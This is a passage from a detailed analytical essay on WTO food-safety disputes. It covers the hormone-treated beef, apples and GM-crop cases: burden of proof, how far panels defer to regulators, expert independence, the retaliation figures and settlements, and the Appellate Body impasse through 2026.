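The Appellate Body held that the panel should have looked further into what the study implied for the other five hormones, since low natural production was a key reason the European committee could not set a safe threshold for any of them. It faulted the panel for asking whether the study overturned existing knowledge, when a reasonable doubt about the old assessment would have been enough. It did not find that the study made the evidence insufficient.

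The Appellate Body also corrected the panel on international standards. A complaining state may use JECFA's assessments as evidence that scientists knew enough to assess the risk, but the importing state may rebut them. The panel had reasoned that, because the treaty presumes measures conforming to Codex standards are lawful, the evidence behind those standards must be sufficient, and it had used that evidence as a benchmark against Europe. The Appellate Body replied that the presumption protects states that follow the standard and creates no extra burden for those that do not. A panel must assess, on its merits, each gap in the evidence that a state identifies.

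The Appellate Body also found that a state's chosen level of protection can have some bearing on whether there is enough evidence to assess a risk. It thought the panel had been too rigid in treating the two as unrelated, because a state that wants more protection than Codex provides may need to study things that the international experts did not. A country particularly concerned about small children, for example, may need data on them. But the state's choice cannot determine the answer in advance, and deciding whether the evidence is sufficient must remain "a rigorous and objective process".

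The Appellate Body made no finding on the legality of either Europe's provisional bans or its permanent one. It said that the panel had made too many errors, including in its choice of experts, and that the facts were too contested for the Appellate Body to decide the question itself.

### Is the rule too narrow?

Article 5.7 was easier to use after 2008, but it can still seem badly suited to new technologies. It requires some indication of risk before a state may act. A new product has no track record, so a lack of warning signs may only mean that nobody has looked for them. The evidence looks sufficient because regulators can assess the harms they already know how to test for. A harm that takes thirty years to appear looks like the theoretical uncertainty that regulators must ignore under the treaty. Europe raised this problem when it argued that the evidence on hormones was insufficient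 because cancer takes so long to develop.

The importing state may also struggle to meet its duty to seek more evidence when its opponent has that evidence and will not share it. The company that makes a product often holds the best data, and in the first hormones case Europe never saw the confidential American and Canadian studies of MGA.

The argument against a wider rule is that almost any ban would satisfy it. There is always another study to do, and if the need for one were enough, a government could keep out foreign fruit for as long as it failed to fund the research. Japan's rule on varieties came close to this, since the information was easy to collect and Japan had not collected it. Canada made a similar argument about the level of protection in the second hormones case. It warned that the logic of the treaty would collapse if the sufficiency of evidence depended on how much risk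 a state accepts. A state that wanted no risk could say that no evidence was ever enough. Prévost regards the existing conditions as "rigorous, yet realistic" safeguards against protectionism.

This argument is strongest as a defence of the duties to look for evidence and review the measure. They are a fairly light burden for an honest government, which would want to know the answer anyway, but are difficult to meet for one that is only protecting its farmers. The argument is weaker as a defence of the rule that a state must have some sign of danger before it acts. A government worried about an entirely new product may reasonably want to test it first, and the duty to look for evidence would already stop it from using the need for tests as a permanent excuse. But without that rule, every new product would be open to a provisional ban, and exporters would bear the cost of the wait even if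 there had never been any reason for concern. An approval procedure is probably a better answer, since it lets a state examine a new product before sale and the delay rule limits how long the procedure may take.

It is less clear whether a state can keep a provisional measure when honest research fails to resolve the doubt. In the apples case, the Appellate Body accepted that evidence can be insufficient even after a great deal of research. In 2008 it described insufficiency as temporary, lasting only until the importing state obtains better evidence. A state might search properly for twenty years without finding any. It could presumably keep its measure, since the time allowed depends on how difficult the information is to obtain, but none of these rulings settled the point. Japan had not searched properly, the evidence on GM crops was sufficient from the start, and in the second hormones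 case neither the panel nor the Appellate Body decided whether Europe was searching hard enough.

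## Who judges the science: burden of proof, deference and experts

In a dispute over hormones, the trade officials or lawyers on a WTO panel may have to follow an argument about DNA damage in mice. How much their own view of the science matters depends on which government has the burden of proof, how closely the panel may re-examine a regulator's work, and which scientists they consult. One panel's choice of two scientists was one reason its findings on hormone-treated beef were overturned in 2008.

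### Which side has to prove its case

The panel in the first hormones case began with the ordinary rule. A complaining state must make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win if the other side does not answer. Only then does the defending state have to refute the claim. But the panel went on to say that the SPS Agreement is different, and that the burden of producing evidence falls on the state whose health measure is under attack. It gave three reasons:

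- Many of the articles begin with the words "Members shall ensure that".
- Under Article 5.8, a state whose measure holds back another's exports, and does not rest on an international standard, must explain its reasons if the exporter's government asks.
- Article 3.2 presumes that measures conforming to international standards are lawful, so the panel inferred that a state whose measures do not conform must justify them.

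In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body rejected all three inferences. A promise to do something does not settle who must later prove whether the state kept it. Article 5.8 mostly matters before a dispute starts. It lets the exporter's government ask for the reasons behind a measure, and the answer may help that government carry the burden of proof by revealing how weak the reasons are. The third inference did not follow from its premise, and the Appellate Body thought that a special burden of proof for departing from Codex would often amount to a penalty.

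A panel must therefore take each article in turn and ask first whether the complaining state has made its case. Under Article 5.1 this is easier than it sounds, because the complaining state has to make a case that the other state has no proper risk assessment, not prove that its own product is safe. Suppose a country bans imported oysters because of a toxin. The exporting country asks for the reasons, receives two general papers on the toxin, and points out that neither deals with oysters. That would probably be enough to require the importing country to answer, and it would lose if it had nothing else.

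This helps explain why Europe won the argument about the burden of proof in 1998 but still lost the case. The burden matters more under Article 5.6, where the complaining state has to show that a less trade-restrictive measure would work. Canada failed to show this in the salmon dispute.

The burden of proof was harder to assign in the second hormones case because Europe was now the complainant, but the dispute was still about its own ban. The panel presumed that both Europe and its opponents had acted in good faith. It concluded that these presumptions eventually "neutralized" each other, so each side had to prove its own allegations.

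In October 2008 the WTO Appellate Body said it had difficulty following this reasoning because it could not tell which side had to prove what. A government may act in good faith and still break the rules. The Appellate Body held that a state which claims to have corrected a measure must describe the new one clearly and explain how it fixes the old faults, well enough to win the case if the other side does not respond. That seems fair, since that state wrote the new measure.

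### When the complaining state holds the data

The rule is harder to defend when the complaining state knows more about the product than the state that bans it, as with the hormone MGA. The United States and Canada had kept their MGA studies confidential, but the panel still found that they had made a prima facie case against the European ban. Europe appealed, arguing that the panel was fundamentally wrong to condone the two countries' refusal to share the studies.

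The panel had said that its scientific advisers knew of no public study evaluating the safety of MGA. One of them, Dr Ritter, had seen only proprietary information and had not used it. Another, Dr McLean, had not commented on MGA because there was little data. The panel did not mention that a third adviser, Dr André, had called MGA a "real risk", or that a fourth, Dr Lucier, had said that it was about thirty times as potent as progesterone and that it worked when swallowed.

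The WTO Appellate Body accepted this, because neither remark contradicted the point that no public study existed, and a panel may generally choose which evidence to discuss. Europe also complained that the panel had never asked for the missing data. The Appellate Body replied that the rules give a panel the right to seek information from any person or body it thinks appropriate, but do not oblige it to do so.

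The gap in the evidence counted against Europe, although its opponents could have filled it. The reasoning is consistent, because it is possible to show that Europe had no risk assessment for MGA without knowing whether MGA is safe. But the studies could have changed the argument. They might have been as reassuring as the two governments implied, or contained the warning signs that Europe needed.

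A state in this position can pay for its own research, as Europe did after it lost. It can also refuse to approve a product until the manufacturer hands over the data, which is another advantage of an approval procedure over a ban. Banning the product first is risky because the state may not obtain the other side's files during the dispute.

### How far a panel should defer

Europe also argued in 1998 that the panel should have deferred to its scientific judgement. It described two possible standards of review. In a *de novo* review, the panel decides afresh whether the national authority was correct. Under deference, the panel checks whether the authority followed the required procedure, without repeating the investigation. Europe wanted a "deferential reasonableness standard" for all highly complex questions of fact, including risks from toxins and contaminants.

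It took this standard from another WTO treaty, the Anti-Dumping Agreement, which regulates the duties that states impose on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Under that treaty, a panel must accept a national authority's findings of fact if the authority established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias, even if the panel would have reached a different conclusion.

The Appellate Body refused to apply the anti-dumping standard of review to health measures because nothing in the SPS Agreement adopts it. When governments concluded the trade negotiations, their ministers also agreed to consider after three years whether the standard could apply more generally, so they evidently knew that it did not yet apply beyond anti-dumping. The Appellate Body also reasoned that the standard of review reflects how much authority governments have given to the WTO and how much they have kept,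 and that a tribunal that invented its own standard would upset that balance.

The WTO's Appellate Body took the standard for reviewing a government's scientific findings from Article 11 of the WTO's rules on disputes, which requires panels to make "an objective assessment of the facts". A panel should not decide the science afresh, because it is badly placed to do so. It also should not accept whatever the government has found, because then it would not be assessing the facts. This standard does not cover questions of law. A panel decides what a phrase such as "based on" means without deferring to the regulating state.

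This gave a panellist assessing a toxicology report little guidance, since almost everything lies somewhere between a fresh decision and total deference. The Appellate Body was clearer about when a panel fails to be objective, but it set the bar very high. Europe had accused the panel of disregarding and distorting evidence. The Appellate Body held that those words imply an error so bad that it casts doubt on the panel's good faith, which is more than an error of judgement.

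The panel made mistakes with the expert evidence. It read Lucier's estimate of up to one cancer in a million as covering all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he meant only the small part that came from the treatment. It also reported that its experts had made clear that farmers would be about as likely to abuse the hormones under a ban as under controlled use, when the experts had said they were speculating or had added strong reservations. This second mistake affected one of Europe's better arguments, the danger of misuse. The Appellate Body acknowledged both mistakes but decided that neither was serious enough for Europe's objection to succeed. Appeals are limited to questions of law, so weighing the evidence is mainly the panel's job, and a state has little protection if the panel does it carelessly.

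### What a panel has asked since 2008

The second hormones case produced a much more usable test. By then Europe had paid for seventeen studies, and its scientific committee had issued the three opinions on which the permanent ban on oestradiol-17β relied. The WTO Appellate Body held that a panel should not ask whether such a risk assessment is correct. It should ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support it. The panel should

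1. identify the scientific basis of the measure,
2. check that this comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it,
3. check that the state reasoned from it objectively and coherently, so that the evidence supports the conclusions, and
4. decide whether the results sufficiently warrant the measure.

The dispute over how oestradiol causes cancer matters because the mechanism affects whether there is a safe dose. If the hormone promotes tumours only through its normal hormonal activity, a small enough dose should have no effect. If it or its breakdown products damage DNA (genotoxicity), there may be no completely safe dose. Europe's committee took the second view and concluded that any extra exposure from treated meat was a potential risk, especially for young children.

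The panel's experts disagreed with one another. Dr Boobis saw no good evidence that oestradiol damages DNA in living animals. Dr Guttenplan pointed to an effect in the skin of mice and thought the evidence had become much stronger. Dr Cogliano said the evidence had not shown whether there was a safe threshold. Europe assumed there was none, the United States and Canada assumed there was one, and each side interpreted the data accordingly.

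The panel more or less chose between these views, as it would have to if it wanted the correct answer. It summarized the experts' replies at length, sometimes following the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best argued. It concluded that the evidence did not support Europe. The Appellate Body objected that the panel should have started with the studies that Europe's committee cited, which the panel's analysis did not mention. It said the panel should then have considered whether Cogliano's answer meant that Europe's position had some scientific acceptance, because a minority view would have been enough.

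The panel had also noted that three of its experts saw no appreciable risk of cancer from the residues in treated meat. The Appellate Body replied that it was not the job of the panel or its experts to decide that. A critic of Europe will find this part of the ruling hardest to accept, because the experts who answered thought the risk too small to calculate, and they included Guttenplan, whose other answers had helped Europe. But Europe had said that it would accept no avoidable risk from substances that damage genes, and a state may choose that level of protection if its assessment finds a real risk, however small. The experts' reassurance also depended on farmers using the hormones properly.

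That condition led to another reversal. In 1998 Europe had lost its argument about misuse for lack of evidence. This time its committee reported that wrongly placed implants and incorrect doses could raise oestradiol and its breakdown products in meat to between two and several hundred times the level in untreated meat. Europe had also sent inspectors to study controls in the United States and Canada. The panel set this evidence aside on the ground that Europe had not specifically evaluated the risk from residues. The Appellate Body called that conclusion premature, because the panel could not judge how well Europe had evaluated the residues without considering what raised their levels. The United States and Canada answered that farmers have no economic reason to overdose their cattle, which may be true, but the panel never examined the point.

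The Appellate Body agreed with the panel on one issue. Europe still had to connect the harm with residues in meat from treated cattle, and general evidence that oestradiol can cause cancer was not enough. But the Appellate Body made this requirement easier to meet than it had looked in 1998. Europe needed to show only that the residues could be one factor contributing to the harm. It did not have to separate their effect from that of the oestrogen people produce themselves or get from other sources, put a number on the risk, or test the meat on people.

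### Evidence and reasoning in the apples case

Two years later, the apples dispute tested the part of the ruling that concerns reasoning. Australia wanted the lenient test for scientific sources to cover its analysts' own estimates too. New Zealand said this would "shelter" the analysis "from effective review". No one asked the Appellate Body to decide whether the studies behind the analysis were respectable.

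According to the WTO (2017) text of the ruling, the Appellate Body sided with New Zealand because a panel can tell whether the studies support a conclusion only by following the assessors' reasoning. That reasoning includes any estimates of their own that the assessors use to fill gaps. The Appellate Body added that the 2008 test is not a series of steps to follow mechanically.

New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT, called the ruling a "solid win". It means that a regulator gets the least deference where it has the least data. Those are the cases in which a government can most easily arrive at the answer it wants, because there are no measurements to contradict it. That is a reason for less deference, though it may seem backwards because those cases also most need expert judgement.

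### Choosing and questioning the experts

A panel that needs scientific advice may consult scientists individually or set up a group of experts to write a joint report. Both hormones panels preferred individuals because they wanted to hear a range of opinions. The first panel consulted five scientists and a specialist on Codex, including nationals of each party. It questioned them at a two-day meeting in February 1997, according to its WTO report.

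In the second case there were six scientists, and the procedure had become more formal:

- Candidates supplied a list of their publications. They also had to declare any work for the industries concerned or for regulators dealing with similar issues, and any funding or advice that linked them to either.
- The parties saw these declarations and could raise "compelling objections", but the panel made the final choice.
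- The experts answered written questions, and then attended a meeting at which the panel and the parties could question them.

The experts have no vote, and a panel may reject their advice. But when a panel cannot evaluate the studies itself, as this one admitted, the experts' answers may effectively decide the case. The WTO Appellate Body therefore limited what a panel may ask. Experts can help it identify the scientific basis of a measure and judge whether that basis comes from a respectable source, whether the reasoning is coherent, and whether the results warrant the measure. But the panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusions as the regulator.

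Europe objected to two of the six experts, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis. Some of its objections were weak. It cited Boisseau's statement to the French Senate in 1996 that the natural hormones were not dangerous, but he had been discussing veterinary treatment. Boobis had received money from pharmaceutical companies, but Europe produced no evidence that those companies had links with makers of hormones or veterinary drugs. Boisseau had simply declared that, as a former civil servant, he had no conflict of interest. The Appellate Body pointed out that this was for the panel to decide, but accepted that his curriculum vitae had disclosed enough.

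The serious objection to Boisseau and Boobis concerned their work for JECFA, the committee whose assessments underlie the Codex hormone standards. Boisseau was a member from 1987 to 2002 and helped evaluate all six hormones. Boobis was a member from 1997 to 2006 and helped evaluate four. When the committee reassessed the natural hormones in 1999, Boisseau chaired it and Boobis was one of two rapporteurs. Europe argued that JECFA's assessments were out of date and its method unsuitable, so the panel had in effect asked two of the people responsible for those assessments to review a challenge to them.

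The panel saw the two experts' experience with JECFA as an advantage. It needed people who knew the committee's work intimately, and it thought scientists were used to reviewing research that contradicted their own. JECFA also reached its conclusions by consensus, so they were not either expert's personal views. Canada added that excluding everyone who had served on the committee would leave very few qualified people. Europe replied that scientific journals do not ask people to review articles that dispute their own theories.

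The Appellate Body agreed with Europe. The test was whether there was an objective basis for "justifiable doubts" about the two experts' independence. The Appellate Body did not question either expert's competence, and it said that one should expect experts to hold strong views. But people who have joined a consensus naturally identify with it, and those who led the discussion have even more reason to. The two experts' answers confirmed this. When asked what evidence would show a danger from the meat, Boisseau wanted data showing that JECFA's acceptable daily intakes were not cautious enough, or that people eating treated beef would exceed them. Europe had already complained, in written comments of June 2006 reprinted in the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2017), that Boisseau took no account of progress in toxicology since JECFA's earlier reports.

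The panel had relied on the two experts throughout, so it was doubtful that their evidence could be separated from the rest of its analysis. The Appellate Body found that consulting them had denied Europe a fair hearing and compromised the panel's impartiality. It said this alone could invalidate the findings on hormones, but it also examined the panel's other errors.

Canada's practical worry was reasonable, because few people understand the risks from hormone residues and many of the best have advised the bodies that set the standards. The Appellate Body accepted that finding experts is difficult, but thought this did not excuse an unfair hearing. The panel could also have avoided the problem by letting JECFA, to which it had sent written questions, explain its own work while other scientists commented on Europe's. The panel answered that the two former members could speak more freely than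 JECFA's officials. That is true, but it does not explain why the panel also asked them to judge Europe's risk assessment.

### The argument over scrutiny

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel has argued that panels should adjust how closely they review a measure to how uncertain the science is and how much the public disputes the issue. This would suit the differences between the apples and hormones disputes. A careful outsider could find Australia's main mistake over apples by working through the analysis. In the hormones dispute, scientists disagreed about basic mechanisms and the European public was frightened. A panel that demanded a tight chain of reasoning there might, in effect, only be substituting its own opinion for Europe's.

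Governments and industries can influence how much the public disputes something. If regulators were treated more leniently when the public protested, farmers who wanted to keep out imports would have a reason to organize protests. Scientific uncertainty is a better guide to how leniently to treat a regulator, but the law already allows for it in other ways, since a state may rely on a minority of scientists or, if the evidence is insufficient, act provisionally.

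Defenders of the existing case law can say that it already varies the scrutiny, and more predictably. Panels give a government latitude in choosing which scientists to believe, but check closely whether its conclusions follow from the science. Lewis credits the apples ruling with clarifying how panels should balance deference and thoroughness. The distinction also suits the lawyers who have to apply it, since they are usually better at spotting a gap in an argument than at judging a scientific study.

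Others fear that under this kind of review regulators may write their assessments for a future panel, defending every estimate and leaving out doubts that an opponent could quote. Australia complained that the apples panel wanted to know exactly how its analysts had reached each judgement. Europe needed seventeen studies for its second defence, and few governments could afford that. These problems are real, but they are partly unavoidable if there is to be any review at all, and a state whose exports are shut out can hardly accept a risk assessment that it may not question.

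A harder problem for the defenders is that evidence and reasoning are sometimes hard to separate. Europe claimed, for example, that no dose of oestradiol is safe. If that is a scientific opinion, a panel should accept it as long as respectable scientists hold it. But Cogliano described it as an assumption that Europe used to interpret the data. Under the apples ruling, a judgement that assessors make to get past a gap in the evidence is part of their reasoning, and a panel may ask whether the evidence supports it. The same sentence in a risk assessment could therefore pass or fail depending on how the panel classified it. The Appellate Body made no finding on the oestradiol ban, so it did not have to decide which description was right.

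## What happened after the rulings: compliance, retaliation and settlement

WTO members adopted the hormones rulings in February 1998, and an arbitrator gave the EC fifteen months to comply. The ban was still in force when the deadline passed on 13 May 1999. Four days later the United States asked for permission to retaliate against $202 million worth of European goods a year. The EC replied that the ban cost American exporters $53.3 million a year at most. The three members of the original panel then had to decide, as arbitrators, how much trade the ban was blocking.

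### Putting a figure on the ban

The arbitrators asked what the United States would export each year if Europe had lifted the ban at the deadline. Their July 1999 decision, published by the WTO, deals separately with high-quality beef and edible offal, such as tongues and livers.

A European quota limited American and Canadian beef sales to a combined 11,500 tonnes a year, with or without the ban. Europe said the two countries had never filled it. The arbitrators assumed they would have done so without the ban, since other countries filled similar quotas and the American beef industry was huge. They assigned the United States 92% of the quota and valued the beef at $5,342 a tonne. Offal had no quota, so they started from average American exports in 1986–88, before the ban, and cut that figure by 18.4% because Europeans had come to eat less offal.

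The arbitrators then subtracted the value of the hormone-free meat that Americans could still sell in Europe. They estimated these sales at three-quarters of their recent level, because European officials had found hormones in supposedly untreated American meat and had begun to test every shipment. Finally, they deducted offal used in pet food, which the ban did not cover.

| US$ million a year | High-quality beef | Edible offal |
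|---|---|---|
| Exports without the ban | 56.5 | 90.4 |
| Exports expected with the ban | −23.9 | −1.8 |
| Pet food | – | −4.4 |
| Trade lost (rounded) | 32.7 | 84.1 |

The total was $116.8 million a year, 58% of what the United States had asked for and about twice Europe's figure. Although the public dispute had mostly been about steak, nearly three-quarters of the total was for offal.

The United States had also claimed $20.1 million a year for sales it would have made if its marketing campaigns in Europe had not stopped in 1989. The arbitrators rejected this claim because they measured losses against what would have happened if Europe had lifted the ban in May 1999, not if it had never imposed it. WTO remedies are prospective, so an exporter gets nothing for sales it lost before the compliance deadline. The arbitrators also found no basis in the rules for retaliation "of a punitive nature".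 A state that loses a case can therefore keep an unlawful measure without penalty while the case runs and during the compliance period that follows. In the hormones dispute, this lasted three and a half years, from the American complaint in January 1996 to the authorization of retaliation on 26 July 1999.

On the same day, Canada received authorization for C$11.3 million a year, according to *WT/DS48*, the European Commission's summary of the Canadian case. The summary also confirms the American figure.

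### Who paid

The United States imposed duties of 100% on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, the amount the arbitrators had awarded. It could choose the goods from a list it had given the WTO. The list covered $918 million of trade and included truffles, chestnuts, oats, Roquefort cheese and pork, and the pork alone was worth more than the whole award. The arbitrators could check the total but had no power to decide which goods were fairer targets.

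Importers paid these duties to the US government, so none of the money went to American ranchers. Most of the European producers who lost sales had nothing to do with the hormone ban. Retaliation is meant to make such producers press their own governments to comply. A state can spread the pressure by changing the list of products from time to time, which trade officials call a "carousel". The United States told the arbitrators that it had no current intention of doing this. It considered changing the list in 2000 but did not, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a case history by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

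The pressure did not get the ban lifted. Europe revised it in 2003, and the 2008 ruling left both the ban and the sanctions in place.

### Beef without hormones

In December 2008 the EU began a new proceeding to establish that its revised ban was lawful. In January 2009 the outgoing Bush administration announced a new list of products, with higher duties on some of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EU called this an "escalation" but held off further action until the Obama administration had reviewed the decision. The new administration delayed the changes while the two sides negotiated.

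The United States and the EU signed a memorandum of understanding on 13 May 2009, ten years after the EU missed its deadline to comply. The EU kept its ban and in return opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle that had not received growth hormones. The two sides also suspended their litigation. The United States gave up the new carousel sanctions and kept duties on a shorter list of products, which covered $79 million less trade than the original list, according to EUbusiness (2009). In May 2011, it announced the end of the remaining duties. Canada made a similar deal with the EU that year.

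This exchange was sensible because Europe could offer better access without admitting hormone-treated beef, and American ranchers willing to raise cattle without hormones gained a market. But it did nothing for the farmers who used hormones, even though they had won the case.

The quota grew to 45,000 tonnes a year, but other countries could use it too, and the American beef industry complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina had filled it. In December 2016 USTR took steps to bring back the sanctions. The two sides avoided this with a 2019 agreement that reserved part of the quota for the United States. The American share began at 18,500 tonnes in 2020 and was due to reach 35,000 tonnes in 2026. The ban on hormone-treated beef remains, and USTR still lists the case as pending.

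### Biotech: two settlements and a truce

The EC had twelve months to comply with the rulings on GM crops, until November 2007. All three complaining states then extended the deadline to 11 January 2008, but took different courses of action after that.

Canada kept extending the deadline, usually by a few months at a time, until it settled the case on 15 July 2009. The EU agreed to hold talks with Canadian officials twice a year about access for GM crops. It did not promise to change its law, and the European Commission's *Commission Press Release (IP/09/1142)* (2009) said the EU was "not expected to modify" its rules. Argentina settled in March 2010, also in exchange for a regular dialogue, according to the European Commission's *EU and Argentina settle WTO case on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2010).

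Canada's trade minister, Stockwell Day, said the outcome showed that "the WTO dispute settlement process works" and promised better access for canola growers, as Top Crop Manager's *Canada and European Communities end GMO dispute* (2009) reported. The American biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2009), welcomed the gain for canola but called the European approval system "broken", and counted 70 products awaiting approval, up from 40 a year earlier. As evidence that procedures were working normally, the Commission cited 21 approvals in the almost six years since the WTO had set up the panel. The two counts are compatible because Europe had started approving products again, but more slowly than companies were applying.

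The United States never settled with the EU. It asked for authority to retaliate on 17 January 2008, the EU objected to the amount, and the matter went to arbitration. A month later both governments asked the arbitrator to suspend work. Under their agreement, the arbitration can resume only after a separate ruling on whether the EU has complied. So nobody has put a figure on the trade lost to the moratorium. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* also lists this case as pending.

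Meanwhile, a 2015 EU directive gave member states the right to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop on their territory, on grounds such as land use or farm policy. Unlike the governments behind the nine bans the panel condemned, a government using the directive need not claim that the crop is dangerous. Many of the new bans therefore probably fall outside the SPS Agreement, though the rest of trade law still applies. The directive covers planting but not the import of grain for food and feed, which limits the losses to exporters.

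Imports still need EU approval, and the member states still cannot agree on it, but the Commission now uses its power to decide. In October 2025 it asked a committee of member-state representatives to approve a GM sugar beet. The vote produced "no opinion", meaning there was no sufficient majority either way, and an appeal committee reached the same result in November. The Commission approved the sugar beet itself in February 2026, about four and a half months after the first vote. A GM soybean took three months by the same route. These dates come from *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

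Canada's complaint has therefore shifted to the stage before the vote. At the seventeenth round of the biotech talks, in December 2025, Canada said that the EU's risk assessments take longer than those of other countries. The Commission answered that much of the time is spent waiting for companies to supply more safety evidence. Canada also asked why approvals have to be renewed, since its own never expire, and why a plant that combines several modifications needs a new assessment when the EU has already assessed each one. Global Affairs Canada's *The Seventeenth Canada-EU Dialogue on Biotech Market Access Issues* (2026) records that the Commission planned no change on either point. The meetings are informative, but after sixteen years they have not given Canada the faster system it wants.

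The United States makes its complaint at Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) meetings in Geneva, where in April 2026 it was still offering advice on how to end "undue delays", according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). The EU reports on its progress at the same meetings and reminds members that the rulings did not cover its approval system as such. By July 2026, the EU's written reports had reached addendum 210.

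### How long it all took

| Dispute | Complaint | Ruling adopted | Settlement | Complaint to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones, United States | January 1996 | February 1998 | May 2009 | 13 years 3 months |
| Hormones, Canada | June 1996 | February 1998 | March 2011 | 14 years 8 months |
| Biotech, Canada | May 2003 | November 2006 | July 2009 | 6 years 2 months |
| Biotech, Argentina | May 2003 | November 2006 | March 2010 | 6 years 10 months |
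| Biotech, United States | May 2003 | November 2006 | None | Over 23 years so far |

The tribunals caused only part of the delay. The panel and the Appellate Body decided the first American hormones case in about two years, but the governments took another eleven to reach a deal. In the Canadian biotech case, the legal proceedings took longer than the negotiations, partly because the panel was slow.

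### An appeal that nobody can hear

All of these disputes produced binding rulings. Since December 2019 a losing state has been able to prevent that.

WTO members appoint the seven judges of the Appellate Body by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States began blocking appointments, and as the judges' terms ran out, the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. The United States objects that the judges had created rights and obligations that the members never agreed to. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

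Most WTO members want the Appellate Body's seats filled. In September 2026 the United States blocked their proposal to do so for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Colombia introduced the proposal again on 24 November on behalf of 132 members, and the United States blocked it for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

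A losing state can still appeal, and the WTO's members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. Since nobody can hear the appeal, it stays pending, so the report never becomes binding, no compliance period begins, and the winning state cannot obtain authority to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits, on the same day that it blocked the appointment of Appellate Body judges for the 95th time. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, called the move "rather contradictory".

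Since then, losing states have responded differently to rulings on food and plant health. In 2022 a panel ruled against Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados. Costa Rica did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report. In December 2024 another panel ruled against Panama's restrictions on meat, dairy products and fruit from Costa Rica. Panama appealed, which left Costa Rica with a favourable report that it cannot enforce.

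Some members have agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). If two of them have a dispute, the loser can appeal to arbitrators under an existing article of the WTO's dispute rules. The EU, Canada and Australia belong to the MPIA, but the United States does not. If the hormones case began today, Canada could probably still get a final ruling against the EU, but the United States would need the EU to accept the panel's report.

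The loss also affects states that defend health measures. Panels made many errors in the disputes over hormones, salmon and Korean food imports, and the Appellate Body often corrected them in the regulating state's favour. A government outside the MPIA that thinks a panel has misread its risk assessment can now only accept the ruling or appeal to a body that can no longer hear the case, even if it would have been willing to comply with a sound ruling.

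The WTO's dispute system seems unlikely to be fully restored soon. Members promised in 2022 to have it fully working by 2024 but missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), a timeline by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, lists no reported progress on this between December 2024 and September 2026. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would eliminate appeals and so stop members from using them to block rulings.

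### Complaining in committee

Most disagreements over health measures never reach a panel. The SPS Committee, which includes all WTO members, meets three times a year, and any member can use a meeting to raise a "specific trade concern" about another's measure. This needs no lawyers, judges or formal ruling. The other government has to answer in front of the whole committee, and countries with the same problem can join in.

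Whitworth (2026) reported in *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* that members raised 71 concerns in November 2025, 76 in March 2026 and 79 in June. They raised 78 in November 2026, of which only five were new. Paraguay, for example, complained about Japan's delays in approving its beef, and Chile objected that Colombia did not recognize it as free of avian influenza.

The WTO (2026) counts 640 concerns between 1995 and the November meeting. Members have reported 326 of them as resolved and 75 as partly resolved, which is 63% together. That is much higher than the share in the Council for Trade in Goods, which deals with trade in goods more generally. Members reported 35% of 241 concerns there as at least partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

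In 2026 the WTO's staff asked 39 members about old concerns that nobody had raised since November 2024. Twenty-five replied, adding 55 resolved concerns and 19 partly resolved ones to the total. The true figure could be higher than 63%, because the other 14 did not reply. But counting a concern as resolved does not establish that the committee was the reason, or that the exporter got what it wanted. For example, an importing country may lift a ban simply because an outbreak has ended.

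Even so, the committee probably settles far more disagreements than the tribunals do, and it does not need the Appellate Body. It works well when the cause is a misunderstanding, missing paperwork or slow officials. It helps less when a government understands the complaint and has decided not to change its policy, as Europe had over hormones.

### Failure, or a price?

The beef ban supports the view that the system failed. The United States and Canada won, and Europe had a legal duty to comply, but thirty years after the complaint European shops still cannot sell the meat. Ranchers received no compensation. Under WTO rules, retaliation is a temporary means of bringing about compliance, not an alternative to it, so it is hard to call this outcome a success.

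The other reading is that the WTO contained the quarrel better than the system before it. In 1989 the United States imposed tariffs on its own. Ten years later it had to prove its case first, and arbitrators cut its demand by more than 40%. Europe disliked the result but did not retaliate. Trade in everything else continued, and the two sides eventually agreed that Europe would keep its ban, which its public wanted, and let Americans sell more beef. Forcing Europe to accept hormone-treated beef that its shoppers did not want might have lost the WTO more support than it gained.

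The second reading fits the hormones dispute better, since no tribunal was likely to persuade Europe to change its position, but it describes the system as a whole poorly. Australia lifted its bans on salmon and apples after it lost, and the EU resumed deciding on GM crops, although new legislation and domestic politics may have contributed as much to that as the panel's ruling. States seem to comply when a measure matters mostly to one industry or a slow bureaucracy, and to resist when the public supports it.

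The amount of retaliation allowed depended on how much the winner could have sold, not on how serious the breach was. Canada won the same case as the United States but received authority to tax only C$11.3 million of goods, which Europe could easily ignore. A small exporter may have no leverage, and taxing its own imports may hurt it more than its opponent. The method also needs a sales history. The arbitrators could estimate the trade in offal because Americans had sold it in Europe before the ban. They would have had much less evidence for a product that had never been on the market.

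The $116.8 million figure also depended on a ruling that Europe could not veto. Europe accepted the figure because the rules made the arbitrators' decision final, and the arbitrators could set it only because WTO members had adopted the reports against Europe. Today, a losing state can block adoption by appealing "into the void", to an Appellate Body that has no members, so the dispute never reaches arbitration over retaliation. The winning state can then drop the matter, negotiate without a binding ruling, or impose tariffs on its own authority, as the United States did in 1989.

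## Similar tests before other tribunals: Mexican corn and North Sea sandeels

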